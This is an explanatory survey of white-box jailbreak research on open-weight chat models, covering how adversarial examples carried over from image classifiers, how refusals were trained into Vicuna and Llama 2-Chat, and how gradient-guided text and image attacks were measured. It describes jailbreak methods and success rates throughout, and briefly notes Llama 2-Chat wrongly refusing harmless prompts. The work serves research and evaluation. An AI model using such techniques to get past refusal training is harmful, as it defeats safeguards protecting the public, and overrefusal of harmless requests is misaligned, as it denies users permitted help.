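# Open-weight chat models and white-box jailbreak research

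## Background: gradients, access and refusals

An open-weight chat model is a language model tuned for conversation whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone can download and run. Developers usually put chat models through refusal training, which teaches them to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with such a request anyway. White-box jailbreak research uses the model's weights to search for jailbreaks. It became practical in 2023, when developers released the weights of two chat models that refused harmful requests, Vicuna and then Llama 2. The methods and many of the researchers came from an older field, which studies how tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier.

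### Adversarial examples

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in pixel values and outputs a label. Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that they could change a network's label for a picture almost at will by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of VGG-19, a widely used classifier that might correctly recognize a tiger cat but label the same picture a bus after a slight change to the pixels.

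The change has to be specific, and the attacker finds it with the same tool that trains the network. During training, a developer adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is, on a fixed set of pictures. The attacker leaves the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the loss.

The standard procedure is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. Take the picture and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to it, that is, how much the loss would change if each pixel value rose a little. Move every value one small step in whichever direction raises the loss. If any value has now strayed further from the original than the rules allow, pull it back to the limit. Then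 compute the gradient afresh at the new picture, and repeat. One round looks like this:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ rounds, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the weights, $L$ the loss and $\alpha$ the step size. $\Pi$ is the projection, which pulls the picture back into the set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes around the original. The name includes "descent" because the procedure descends on the negative of the loss, which increases the loss itself.

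Without the limit, an attacker could simply swap in a photograph of a bus. Athalye and Carlini (2018) set it at 4/255 in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, so a pixel value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 could change by at most 4. The search is surprisingly dependable within such limits. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several sample pictures, and the final losses for a given picture were close together. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

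Gradient-based attacks are harder on text than on images because an attacker can change a pixel value slightly but can't make a similarly small change from one word to another. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, expected ordinary gradient descent to be ineffective on such discrete inputs. An attacker can still compute a language model's gradient, but following it leads to points between tokens, which don't correspond to any text.

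### What an attacker can compute

All of this requires white-box access, meaning access to the weights and therefore to the gradients and internal activations (the intermediate values inside the network). An attacker with a chat model's weights can compute the exact probability of any chosen reply, then use one backward pass through the network to get the gradient of that probability with respect to every input token. White-box access also allows fine-tuning, as *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) notes, so the attacker can retrain the model.

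Black-box access gives an attacker only the model's outputs, sometimes with probabilities. If the probabilities are visible, the attacker can estimate the gradient rather than compute it, by changing one input value at a time and measuring how the probability changes. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the simplest version of this method needs roughly that many queries for each step. Against a chat model, the attacker can do the equivalent by editing the prompt and keeping each edit that makes an agreeing first word more likely.

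An attacker who sees only the final output learns whether an input worked but not how close it came. That can be enough to fool an image classifier. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack starts from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong, which can be random noise, and takes small random steps toward the original photograph, keeping only the steps after which the label is still wrong. On VGG-19 the median squared distortion was 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Of the three gradient-based attacks in the comparison, the best achieved 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ and the other two did worse than the Boundary Attack. So fooling a classifier does not require gradients. The method does not transfer easily to chat models, though, because it needs a starting input that already succeeds, and finding one that a chat model doesn't refuse is what the attacker is trying to do.

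An attacker without the weights can work on a different model instead. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues noticed that adversarial examples made on one network often fooled another, even one trained on different pictures. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes the resulting attack, in which the attacker trains a surrogate model, attacks it with full access, and tries the results on the real target. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one it was developed on. Transfer is usually less reliable than a direct attack. For example, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened kept 46% accuracy against white-box attack and more than 64% against black-box and transfer attacks.

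Image researchers could train a surrogate on a modest budget. Few research groups could afford to train a large language model, so those studying chat models generally had to use a surrogate that someone else had released.

An open-weight model has to come with its weights, but it need not be open-source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024 that also requires the training code and enough detail about the training data for others to re-create the system. Meta's Llama models are open-weight, but Meta did not disclose where the training data came from, and the license forbids some uses. These limits don't prevent researchers from computing a gradient, but missing information about training can make a result harder to explain. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable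 Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) complain that even with open-weight models, researchers know little about the training data or the specific safety measures.

### Where refusals come from

A chat model begins as a base model, which learns to predict the next token in text, much of it from the internet. In a December talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023) put the amount of text at roughly 10 trillion tokens, though he said he did not know the companies' real figures. A base model is a poor assistant because it continues text, and internet text contains few examples of an instruction followed by a helpful answer. Developers therefore train it further on worked examples of instructions and answers (instruction tuning) and on human judgments of which replies are better (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

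The model learns to refuse at this second stage. The additional data includes harmful requests paired with polite refusals, and the model generalizes from a limited number of these examples to harmful requests it has never seen. Kolter thought this worked well in normal use. But the process doesn't remove what the base model learned about, say, hotwiring a car, and in his description the developers have "just kind of plastered over it." This is one researcher's picture of what happens inside the network, and he offered no measurement of it in the talk. However, a jailbroken model must still have the relevant knowledge to give a competent answer.

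People found jailbreaks by hand before anyone used optimization to find them. Carlini and colleagues describe an early approach to ChatGPT in which users posed as researchers studying the harms of language models and asked for examples of what a model should not say. They compare this to social engineering, since it works by telling the model a plausible story. An input found by optimization doesn't have to include a story and may read as gibberish.

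### Attack success rate

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label changes, but a person or program has to judge whether a chat model's reply counts as a success. The attack success rate is the share of test requests for which an attack succeeds under a stated method of judging.

Suppose a researcher sends a chat model ten harmful requests, each with an attack attached. Three replies contain a stock apology, two only rephrase the request, two agree but then tell a story with no instructions in it, and three give a usable answer. The attack success rate is 70% if the researcher counts every reply without a refusal phrase, but 30% if only usable answers count. If the researcher then sends each request five times and counts it as a success when any of the five replies is usable, two more requests might succeed. That would raise the stricter rate to 50% without any improvement in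 the attack.

The real discrepancies can be much larger. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translated each request into languages scarce in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It scored 96.0% when success meant the absence of refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a second language model graded how specific and convincing the replies were. Of the 50 Vicuna replies they inspected, 31 had only translated the request back into English. They had not checked the stricter grader against human labels, so 2.7% may not be the true figure, but 96.0% is clearly far too high.

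Checking replies for offensive words, rather than for missing apologies, can also give misleading results. Carlini and colleagues counted a reply as toxic if it contained a chosen offensive word, but in one case Vicuna produced the insult and immediately added that it was kidding.

Using the same judge for everything does not settle the matter either. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the rate that a judge will report, on average, as

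$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \mathrm{FPR} \cdot (1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Take two models that an attack truly breaks half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from each. If it recognizes 76% of the successes on the first model and passes 16% of the failures, the reported rate is 46%. If the figures on the second model are 90% and 30%, the reported rate is 60%, and the second model looks weaker when it is not. The design of the judge matters here as well as the model that runs it: in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), automated judges built on the same underlying model still differed substantially in how often they agreed with human labels.

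Attack success rates also depend on the number of tries. If a request has probability $p$ of succeeding on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. When $p$ is 1%, that chance reaches about 60% after 90 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison on Llama 2 in which a new method scored 89% and GCG, a gradient-guided text attack of July 2023, scored 31%. The new method had drawn 392 replies for each request, while GCG had drawn one. They also sent 160 requests to the smallest Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, with no attack and with the randomness of its replies set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success, though by their own account many of the requests were not really harmful, which inflates the figure. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the judge, the requests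 and the number of tries.

### The researchers and their habits

Several researchers who turned to chat models in 2023 had spent years on image classifiers. Nicholas Carlini, at Google, had built his career on breaking other researchers' defenses. Florian Tramèr had proposed a defense in 2017 that trained a classifier on adversarial examples made with several surrogates. Ludwig Schmidt co-wrote the 2017 work on projected gradient descent and, in 2023, wrote with Carlini and Tramèr on chat models. Zico Kolter, of Carnegie Mellon University, had worked on verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that no change within a given limit can alter a network's output.

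Researchers who studied adversarial attacks were used to having a model's weights, partly on principle. Security researchers hold, after the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a system should stay secure even if the adversary knows everything about its design except a replaceable secret such as a key. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues applied this to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), arguing that a defense that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand one who knows less, but not necessarily the reverse. Random testing is no substitute for testing against such an attacker, because it can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker can use gradients to search for one.

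Some defenses made the gradients useless, so projected gradient descent failed to find adversarial examples that still existed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) demonstrated attacks on seven defenses, and the field learned to insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense they target. Schwinn and colleagues count more than 50 published defenses that such attacks eventually got past. This was possible because image researchers generally published their models and defenses openly, so skeptics could download and analyze them.

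Outsiders could use ChatGPT and its leading rivals only through their makers' services, without access to the weights, and could not tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. Kolter said in a December 2023 talk that he had thought he was "finally out" of adversarial attacks before language models brought him back to the subject. He had worked extensively on the same problem in computer vision, where he thought ten years of effort had produced very little progress, mainly because the defenses that helped also made the classifiers less accurate. His group's work on chat models in summer 2023 began, as the image work always had, with a white-box attack, using models whose weights they could download.

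## The 2023 releases and what each one supplied

To attack a chat model with gradients, a research group needed a model with downloadable weights, a license that permitted the work, and hardware requirements that a university could afford to meet. The model also had to refuse harmful requests, since otherwise the attack would have no refusals to overcome. The best-known language models at the start of 2023 each failed to meet at least one of these four conditions. By the end of July, Vicuna and Llama 2-Chat more or less met them all.

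### Why earlier models were not enough

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 with downloadable weights and a permissive license, and its smallest version has 117 million parameters. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced GCG, mentions two attacks on GPT-2. In 2019 a group found inputs on the smallest version that also worked on one about three times as large. In 2023 another group searched GPT-2 for three-token prompts that led to toxic text, and about half of them also worked on davinci-002, a larger OpenAI model. But GPT-2 only continues text and never had refusal training, so researchers could show that an input made toxic output more likely, but not that it got past a safeguard.

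ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, did refuse harmful requests, but OpenAI kept the weights to itself.

*Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta's announcement of February 24, describes LLaMA as a foundation model, meaning a base model that others can tune for particular tasks. Meta had not tuned it to refuse anything, so LLaMA, like GPT-2, gave jailbreak researchers no refusals to overcome. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley compared it with ChatGPT in a U.S. Senate letter (2023) to Mark Zuckerberg. When asked to write a note from someone's supposed son begging for money to get out of trouble, ChatGPT declined on ethical grounds, while LLaMA wrote it. The senators saw this as a danger to the public.

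LLaMA solved the problem of size. According to Meta's paper, *LLaMA* (2023), the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed the much larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks and could run on a single GPU, the type of processor that neural networks normally use. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 gigabytes and those of a 13-billion-parameter model 26. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 140, too much for one of the 80-gigabyte data-center GPUs that Meta used for training. gHacks' *Brace for impact* quotes a user who had loaded the smallest LLaMA in about 22 gigabytes by March 4, within the 24 gigabytes of a high-end gaming card of the time.

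An attacker needs memory for the gradient computation as well as for the weights, and a search like GCG tests a few hundred thousand candidate inputs in one run. These demands favor small models even in a well-equipped laboratory. Zou and colleagues compared methods of direct attack on two models, each with 7 billion parameters.

By March 2023 researchers could get the weights of a good language model, but models that refused requests were scarce. A few months later, Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta (2023) wrote in *Llama 2* that none of the public base models could replace products such as ChatGPT, because companies had tuned those products heavily to human preferences. That tuning could require a lot of computing and human labor, and outsiders often couldn't see how it worked or repeat it.

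### The releases in order

| Date in 2023 | Model | Parameters | License or terms | Source of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 24 | LLaMA (Meta) | 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion | Non-commercial research, with approval case by case | None |
| March 3 | LLaMA, leaked copies | The same | No permission from Meta | None |
| March | Alpaca (Stanford) | 7 billion | Non-commercial, following LLaMA | Any refusals among answers from an OpenAI model |
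| March 30 | Vicuna (LMSYS) | 13 billion at first, 7 to 33 billion by June | Non-commercial, following LLaMA, plus OpenAI's terms for the data | Largely copied from ChatGPT |
| April | MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA | Vicuna's, plus an image encoder | The restrictions on Vicuna | Inherited from Vicuna |
| July 18 | Llama 2-Chat (Meta) | 7, 13 and 70 billion | Research and commercial use, under an acceptable use policy | Meta's own safety tuning |
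| September | Mistral 7B (Mistral AI) | 7 billion | Apache 2.0, with few restrictions | Little deliberate safety tuning |
| October | Zephyr (Hugging Face) | 7 billion | MIT, with few restrictions | Little deliberate safety tuning |

### The LLaMA leak

Meta planned to decide case by case who received LLaMA, and academics, industry laboratories, and people at government and civil society organizations could apply. The model leaked about a week after its release. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* dates the leak to March 3, when someone posted a torrent (a file for peer-to-peer downloading) on the forum 4chan.

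Fortune (2023) was already covering the leak on March 8. The senators wrote that the full model had appeared on BitTorrent "within days of the announcement," and VentureBeat, reporting on their letter in June, also dated the leak to March. Some accounts wrongly give a later date, including a WIRED article about GCG, published the week after the attack appeared, which put the leak in May.

Meta did not deny the leak. In Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson said that some people had tried to get around the approval process, and that Meta still thought its approach balanced responsibility and openness. The company also sent takedown requests calling the copies unauthorized distribution and copyright infringement. Clément Delangue, who runs the model-hosting company Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights.

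A leaked copy therefore met the condition of downloadable weights but not that of permission. It worked as well as an approved copy for computing gradients because the weights were identical. It is hard to say how much the leak contributed to jailbreak research. Academics could get LLaMA by applying for it, and Vicuna's developers, mostly at universities, did not explain in their announcement how they had obtained it. The leak mattered more to people whom Meta would not have approved or who didn't want to wait.

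### How Vicuna came to refuse

Stanford's Alpaca was the first well-known attempt to turn LLaMA into an assistant cheaply. Its developers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, which they had generated with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. The data cost about $500 and the training about $100. Stanford took the public demo down soon after release. Senators attributed the removal to incorrect information and troubling responses.

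Vicuna followed on March 30. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes how a team with members from Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and two other universities fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. The team first converted the pages to plain text, removed some samples it considered inappropriate or low-quality, and split long conversations into pieces the model could handle.

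During this training, the team computed the loss only on the chatbot's side of each conversation. If a user had asked ChatGPT for a phishing email, been refused, and posted the exchange, training on it would adjust Vicuna's weights to make that refusal more probable after similar requests. With enough such exchanges, Vicuna would learn to refuse without anyone on the team writing a refusal.

The announcement doesn't mention refusals, so this explanation is an inference, though a fairly safe one. LLaMA had no refusal training, the team described no safety training of its own, and the ChatGPT conversations are the only other obvious source. Zou and colleagues similarly call Vicuna "in some sense a distilled version" of ChatGPT (distillation means training one model on another's outputs).

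Vicuna would have copied ChatGPT's refusals incompletely, because it could learn only from those that users happened to post. The team may have removed some of these when it filtered out inappropriate material. Some users may also have posted successful jailbreaks, in which case Vicuna would have trained on examples of ChatGPT complying. Outsiders couldn't check, because the team had no plans to release the conversations. The team warned that it had not optimized Vicuna enough to guarantee safety, and its online demo used OpenAI's moderation service to filter out inappropriate inputs. Researchers who downloaded the weights got the model without that filter, which was convenient for studying jailbreaks because any refusal had to come from the model itself.

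Vicuna's low cost was also important because many university groups could afford the fine-tuning. It took eight GPUs one day, or about 192 GPU-hours, and the team put the price at around $300. The team listed 135,000 GPU-hours for the original training of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, roughly 700 times as much. Vicuna was also a reasonably competent assistant. GPT-4, which the team used as a judge, gave Vicuna's answers to 80 questions a total of 638 points and ChatGPT's 693. The team called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific," and it shouldn't carry much weight. Still, a real jailbreak is easier to tell from an incoherent reply when the target can answer questions at all.

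The Vicuna team released its code under a permissive license, but the demo was for non-commercial use only and subject to LLaMA's license, OpenAI's terms for data generated with its models, and ShareGPT's privacy practices. Academic jailbreak research fell within the non-commercial limit, while companies that wanted to build products on Vicuna faced more legal uncertainty.

The name "Vicuna" also covers several models. In June, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) announced version 1.3, which came in sizes from 7 to 33 billion parameters and was trained on a larger set of conversations. Version 1.5, released in August, replaced LLaMA with Llama 2 as the base model. *Characteristic AI Agents via Large Language Models* (2024) uses version 1.5. Two papers that report results on "Vicuna-7B" may have used models with different base models, so readers have to check the version number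 before comparing the results.

MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, both public by mid-April, each joined Vicuna to an image encoder, a network that converts a picture into a form the language model can process. Willison (2023) noted on April 19 that LLaVA's training data came from GPT-4 and raised the same questions about OpenAI's terms. The refusals in these models came from Vicuna, but an attacker could now make small changes to pixel values, as image researchers had long done, instead of searching through tokens.

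### How Meta trained Llama 2-Chat

Meta released Llama 2 on July 18 as both a base model and a chat model. Touvron and colleagues describe the safety training of Llama 2-Chat at length, so researchers attacking it knew far more about where its refusals came from than they did with Vicuna.

Meta chose not to filter the base model's training data aggressively, partly because training on hate speech can make a model better at detecting it. On ToxiGen, a standard test for hateful output, 24.6% of the largest base model's replies were toxic, compared with 0.01% for the tuned chat model of the same size.

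Meta first had annotators write prompts that might draw out an unsafe reply, along with the safe reply the model should give. It trained the model on a few thousand of these demonstrations. The model quickly learned to write safe replies that were often more detailed than the annotators' own, so Meta moved on to training it with human feedback.

To make Llama 2-Chat safer, Meta had annotators write adversarial prompts, compare several of the model's replies to each, and pick the safest. Meta used their choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores how safe a reply is, and then trained Llama 2-Chat to produce replies with high scores. A separate reward model scored helpfulness. To test how much safety data was needed, Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and raised the number of safety examples in steps from none to about 100,000. Safety scores improved markedly,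 while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

The last technique was context distillation. The researchers put an instruction to be safe and responsible in front of an adversarial prompt, collected the model's reply, and trained the model to give that reply to the prompt alone. This built the instruction into the weights. Because the technique sometimes made good replies vaguer, they kept the new reply only if the safety reward model preferred it.

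All this also made the model refuse some harmless requests. It wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts that the researchers had chosen because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack," a kind of candy.

Meta also paid more than 350 people to red-team the model, which means attacking it to find its weaknesses. They included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. Meta measured how many prompts each person found per hour that produced a violating reply. On the 7-billion-parameter model, that rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. Meta had trained a 34-billion-parameter version too, but held it back because it had not had enough time to red-team it.

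Vicuna had no comparable safety training. When Meta had human raters judge several models on about 2,000 adversarial prompts, Llama 2-Chat had among the lowest violation rates and Vicuna among the highest. Meta wrote the prompts and the standards, and its researchers acknowledged that the standards probably favored their own model. Short replies could also keep the rate low. Falcon, another open-weight model, scored about as well as one size of Llama 2-Chat, largely because its replies were only a sentence or two long. Even so, one would expect a gap between Vicuna and Llama 2-Chat given how they were trained.

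Meta's program used attacks that a person could think up and type, such as role play, false premises, deliberate misspellings and requests in other languages. Zou and colleagues thought that alignment training in general prepared models for manual attacks like these. That made sense while manual attacks were the main threat, but it gave little reason to expect models to resist an automated search. Llama 2-Chat had serious safety training, but that training was not aimed at gradient attacks.

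Meta released Llama 2 on more generous terms than LLaMA, allowing both research and commercial use under a policy that prohibited unlawful and certain other uses. Interconnects' *Llama 2* pointed out that this did not make the model truly open-source, but Touvron and colleagues called on academics, among others, to "rigorously analyze and expose the risks" of current AI systems.

Mistral 7B and Zephyr, which came out in the autumn, had even freer licenses and were small enough for almost any laboratory to run. But their developers had put much less work into making them refuse harmful requests, so Llama 2-Chat was still more useful for testing whether an attack could defeat serious safety training.

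### What GCG was developed on

Meta released Llama 2 on July 18, and the GCG paper appeared on July 27. Short accounts often wrongly say that researchers used Llama 2's gradients to find the jailbreak that worked on ChatGPT.

Zou and colleagues used Vicuna and Guanaco, another chat model tuned from LLaMA, to optimize the suffixes (strings of tokens added to the end of a request) that they tried on ChatGPT and other closed models. They optimized two suffixes on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Vicuna models, using different random seeds, and a third on those two models plus Guanaco models of the same sizes. (The introduction to their paper mentions only the smaller Guanaco.) Because the Vicuna based on Llama 2 did not come out until August, all four models must have descended from the original LLaMA, so the transfer results did not depend on the release of Llama 2.

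Zou and colleagues attacked the smallest Llama 2-Chat directly, using its own gradients, and included it among the open models on which they tested the suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco. The direct attacks succeeded, though less often than on Vicuna.

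## The first gradient attacks on open chat models

By June 2023, researchers had Vicuna's weights and several published methods for using gradients on text. Carlini and colleagues tried two of these methods on Vicuna and mostly failed, but their attacks on open models that accept images as well as text succeeded every time. A month later, GCG made text attacks work with the same kind of access as the earlier methods.

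### Text attacks on Vicuna

A gradient step on text ends up between tokens, but researchers had partly worked around this problem well before there were open chat models to attack. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) studied what BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that fill in blanks in text, had learned during training. They searched for a few extra tokens that, placed between a film review and a blank, would make the model fill the blank with a word matching the reviewer's opinion.

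A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network can work with. AutoPrompt takes one of the extra tokens, computes the gradient with respect to its embedding, and gives every possible replacement $w$ a score:

$$s(w) = e_w^{\top} \, \nabla \log p(y \mid x)$$

Here $e_w$ is the embedding of the replacement token $w$, $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the desired answer. A high score predicts that swapping in $w$ would make $y$ more likely. But the score is based on a linear approximation of the log-probability, which can be badly wrong over a jump as large as the one between two tokens. AutoPrompt therefore uses the scores only to make a shortlist, then runs the model on each candidate and keeps the one that works best.

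The resulting prompts could be gibberish, but RoBERTa classified 91% of the test reviews correctly with an AutoPrompt prompt, compared with 85% with a prompt the researchers had written by hand.

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (March 2023) took the approach further with ARCA, an algorithm that goes through a prompt one position at a time, ranks the possible tokens with a gradient, and tests the best ones by running the model. ARCA can also search for a prompt and an output together, which helps an auditor who doesn't know in advance what a model might be made to write. GBDA, a method from 2021, keeps a probability for every token at each position, which gradient descent can adjust smoothly, and converts the probabilities into text at the end. Both methods need white-box access.

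Carlini and colleagues ran ARCA and GBDA under a restriction that applies to real chat models. A chat application inserts a marker after the user's message to open the assistant's turn, and the user can't change it. ARCA's developers had assumed that the attacker controls the text immediately before the model's output. With the marker there instead, the adversarial tokens are further from the reply, which makes the search harder.

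The researchers took harmless conversations from Open Assistant, a public collection of exchanges between people and an assistant. They let each attack add up to 30 tokens before or after the user's question. An attack succeeded if a chosen toxic word or phrase, one to three tokens long, appeared anywhere in the model's reply. They chose toxicity mainly because a program could check for it. They wanted to measure how badly a model could behave in the worst case, not to imitate a particular kind of attacker.

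| Model | ARCA, tokens before the question | ARCA, tokens after the question | GBDA, before | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA, without safety tuning | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

When the tokens came after the question, ARCA succeeded 61% of the time on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna. Vicuna is LLaMA with further tuning, so the tuning probably accounts for much of the difference. Carlini and colleagues accepted that it was an effective defense against the attacks then available. But when the tokens came before the question, ARCA did slightly worse on LLaMA than on Vicuna, even though LLaMA had no refusals to overcome. A low success rate in this experiment could therefore be due to the difficulty of the search rather than anything the model had learned about safety.

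### Testing the attacks on problems with known answers

Vicuna might have been robust, or ARCA and GBDA might have been too weak to find inputs that broke it. Image researchers had already faced this problem with defenses that appeared robust only because they disrupted the gradients that attacks relied on. To find out which explanation was more likely, Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks on problems known to have solutions.

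The researchers used GPT-2 and started with snippets of Wikipedia text that the model nearly always continues in the same way. For example, it almost always writes "Obama" after "Barack," but if there is an opening bracket before the name, it may close the bracket instead. They put every possible short sequence of tokens in front of a snippet, or a random million if there were too many, and recorded the continuations. Then they chose a continuation with a probability of about one in a million and tested whether each attack could find a sequence that produced it. They knew at least one such sequence existed because the brute-force search had already found it.

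ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA 3.1%. Even when allowed ten times as many tokens, ARCA solved only 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%.

Robustness can't explain these failures, because GPT-2 had no refusal training, the target words were harmless, and a working input existed in the attack's search space. If ARCA misses almost nine in ten solutions known to exist on GPT-2, its failure to find a harmful input for Vicuna is weak evidence that none exists.

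ARCA had made the same GPT-2 produce toxic phrases 67% to 84% of the time, and Carlini and colleagues stressed that ARCA and GBDA largely succeeded at the tasks they were designed for. Their own test could be seen as unreasonably hard, but toxic replies from a model tuned to avoid them might also be very rare, and only an attack that is good at finding rare outputs could rule them out. The researchers tested only GPT-2 because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much compute. They assumed that an attack that failed there was unlikely to do better on a chat model with safety tuning. This is plausible, though they did not check it directly.

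The test showed that nobody yet had a good way to find out whether text could break Vicuna.

### Attacks through pictures

Researchers could also attack the same language models through images, without searching through tokens. OpenAI had announced a version of GPT-4 that accepted images, but the public could not use it yet, and researchers had built smaller open models with a similar design. Two of these, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, used Vicuna. LLaMA-Adapter connected an image encoder to LLaMA in a somewhat different way.

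In MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, an image encoder called CLIP converts the picture into lists of numbers. A connecting network turns these into embeddings like those the language model uses for tokens, and the language model processes them together with the user's text. An embedding that comes from a picture does not have to match any token, so an attacker who can supply pictures can use the points between tokens, which are useless to an attacker who can only type.

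An attacker who has all the weights can backpropagate from the probability of a chosen reply through the language model, the connecting network and the encoder to the pixels. The attack is then ordinary projected gradient descent, and it makes little difference that the model outputs sentences rather than a label.

Carlini and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the model began its reply with a chosen toxic phrase. They took the phrases and conversations from the same sources as in the text experiments. The attack succeeded in 100% of cases on MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter. They set no meaningful limit on how much the picture could change, but small changes were enough. The average distortion ranged from 0.86 on LLaVA to 3.91 on LLaMA-Adapter, in the paper's units. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the others, although these averages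 differ by a factor of less than five.

The same technique worked on some requests that the models would normally refuse. The model declined to explain how to get away with murder, but complied when the researchers added an adversarial picture. They attributed its poor advice to the model's limited ability, and expected a better model to give more dangerous answers.

Making a model write a particular phrase is less useful to an attacker than making it stop refusing in general. Qi, Henderson and colleagues tested whether one picture could do this in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023), which appeared shortly before the work by Carlini and colleagues. They collected 66 derogatory sentences about one gender, one race and humanity, and optimized a picture to make MiniGPT-4 more likely to write them. They then showed the model the same picture with each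 of 40 harmful requests, many unrelated to those sentences. They sampled ten replies to each request and read them all to see whether the model had complied.

| Type of request | Ordinary picture | Adversarial picture, no limit on changes | Adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on an identity group | 26.2% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence or crime | 50.1% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
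| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The picture raised compliance in every category, including violence and crime, which the 66 sentences did not cover. The picture also didn't have to look strange. Success rates were still between 50.0% and 80.0% when the researchers started from a photograph of a panda and changed each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255.

Qi and colleagues were surprised that a single picture worked so broadly. They had modeled the attack on prompt tuning, in which developers adjust a model's input instead of its weights, with much the same benefit as fine-tuning. A well-chosen input can adapt a model to a useful task after a few examples, and they intended the picture to adapt it to harmful behavior in the same way. The results fit this idea, though they don't show what happened inside the network.

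MiniGPT-4 was a fairly easy target because it already complied with about half the requests involving violence, crime or disinformation when given an ordinary picture. This is consistent with how unevenly Vicuna had learned refusals from ChatGPT. The attack's effect is therefore the difference between the columns rather than the full 84.0% or 91.1%.

The last column comes from the closest comparison between picture and text attacks that anyone had made on these models. A picture takes up 32 tokens in MiniGPT-4, so Qi and colleagues optimized 32 tokens of text for the same 66 sentences. They ran AutoPrompt's algorithm for as many rounds as the picture attack, using about 12 times as much computation. The text attack did worse in all four categories, and the model complied with fewer violent and criminal requests under it than with no attack.

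Part of the reason may be that an attacker has far more pictures than texts to choose from. Qi and colleagues calculated that there are about $10^{362{,}507}$ possible pictures of the size MiniGPT-4 accepts, but only about $10^{128}$ texts of 32 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. The attacker can also change a picture in small steps. But Qi and colleagues warned against treating the gap in difficulty as permanent, since they had no theoretical guarantee that pictures were easier and a better search method might narrow it.

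A later version of their paper added a LLaVA model built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, which Meta's safety training had made harder to provoke. This time they used 1,225 prompts designed to draw out toxic text and had an automated service score the replies. Without an attack, the service flagged 9.2% of the replies from the Llama 2 version and 34.8% of those from MiniGPT-4. With a picture optimized on the model under attack, the figures rose to 52.3% and 67.2%. Llama 2-Chat's safety training clearly helped, but it did not prevent the attack.

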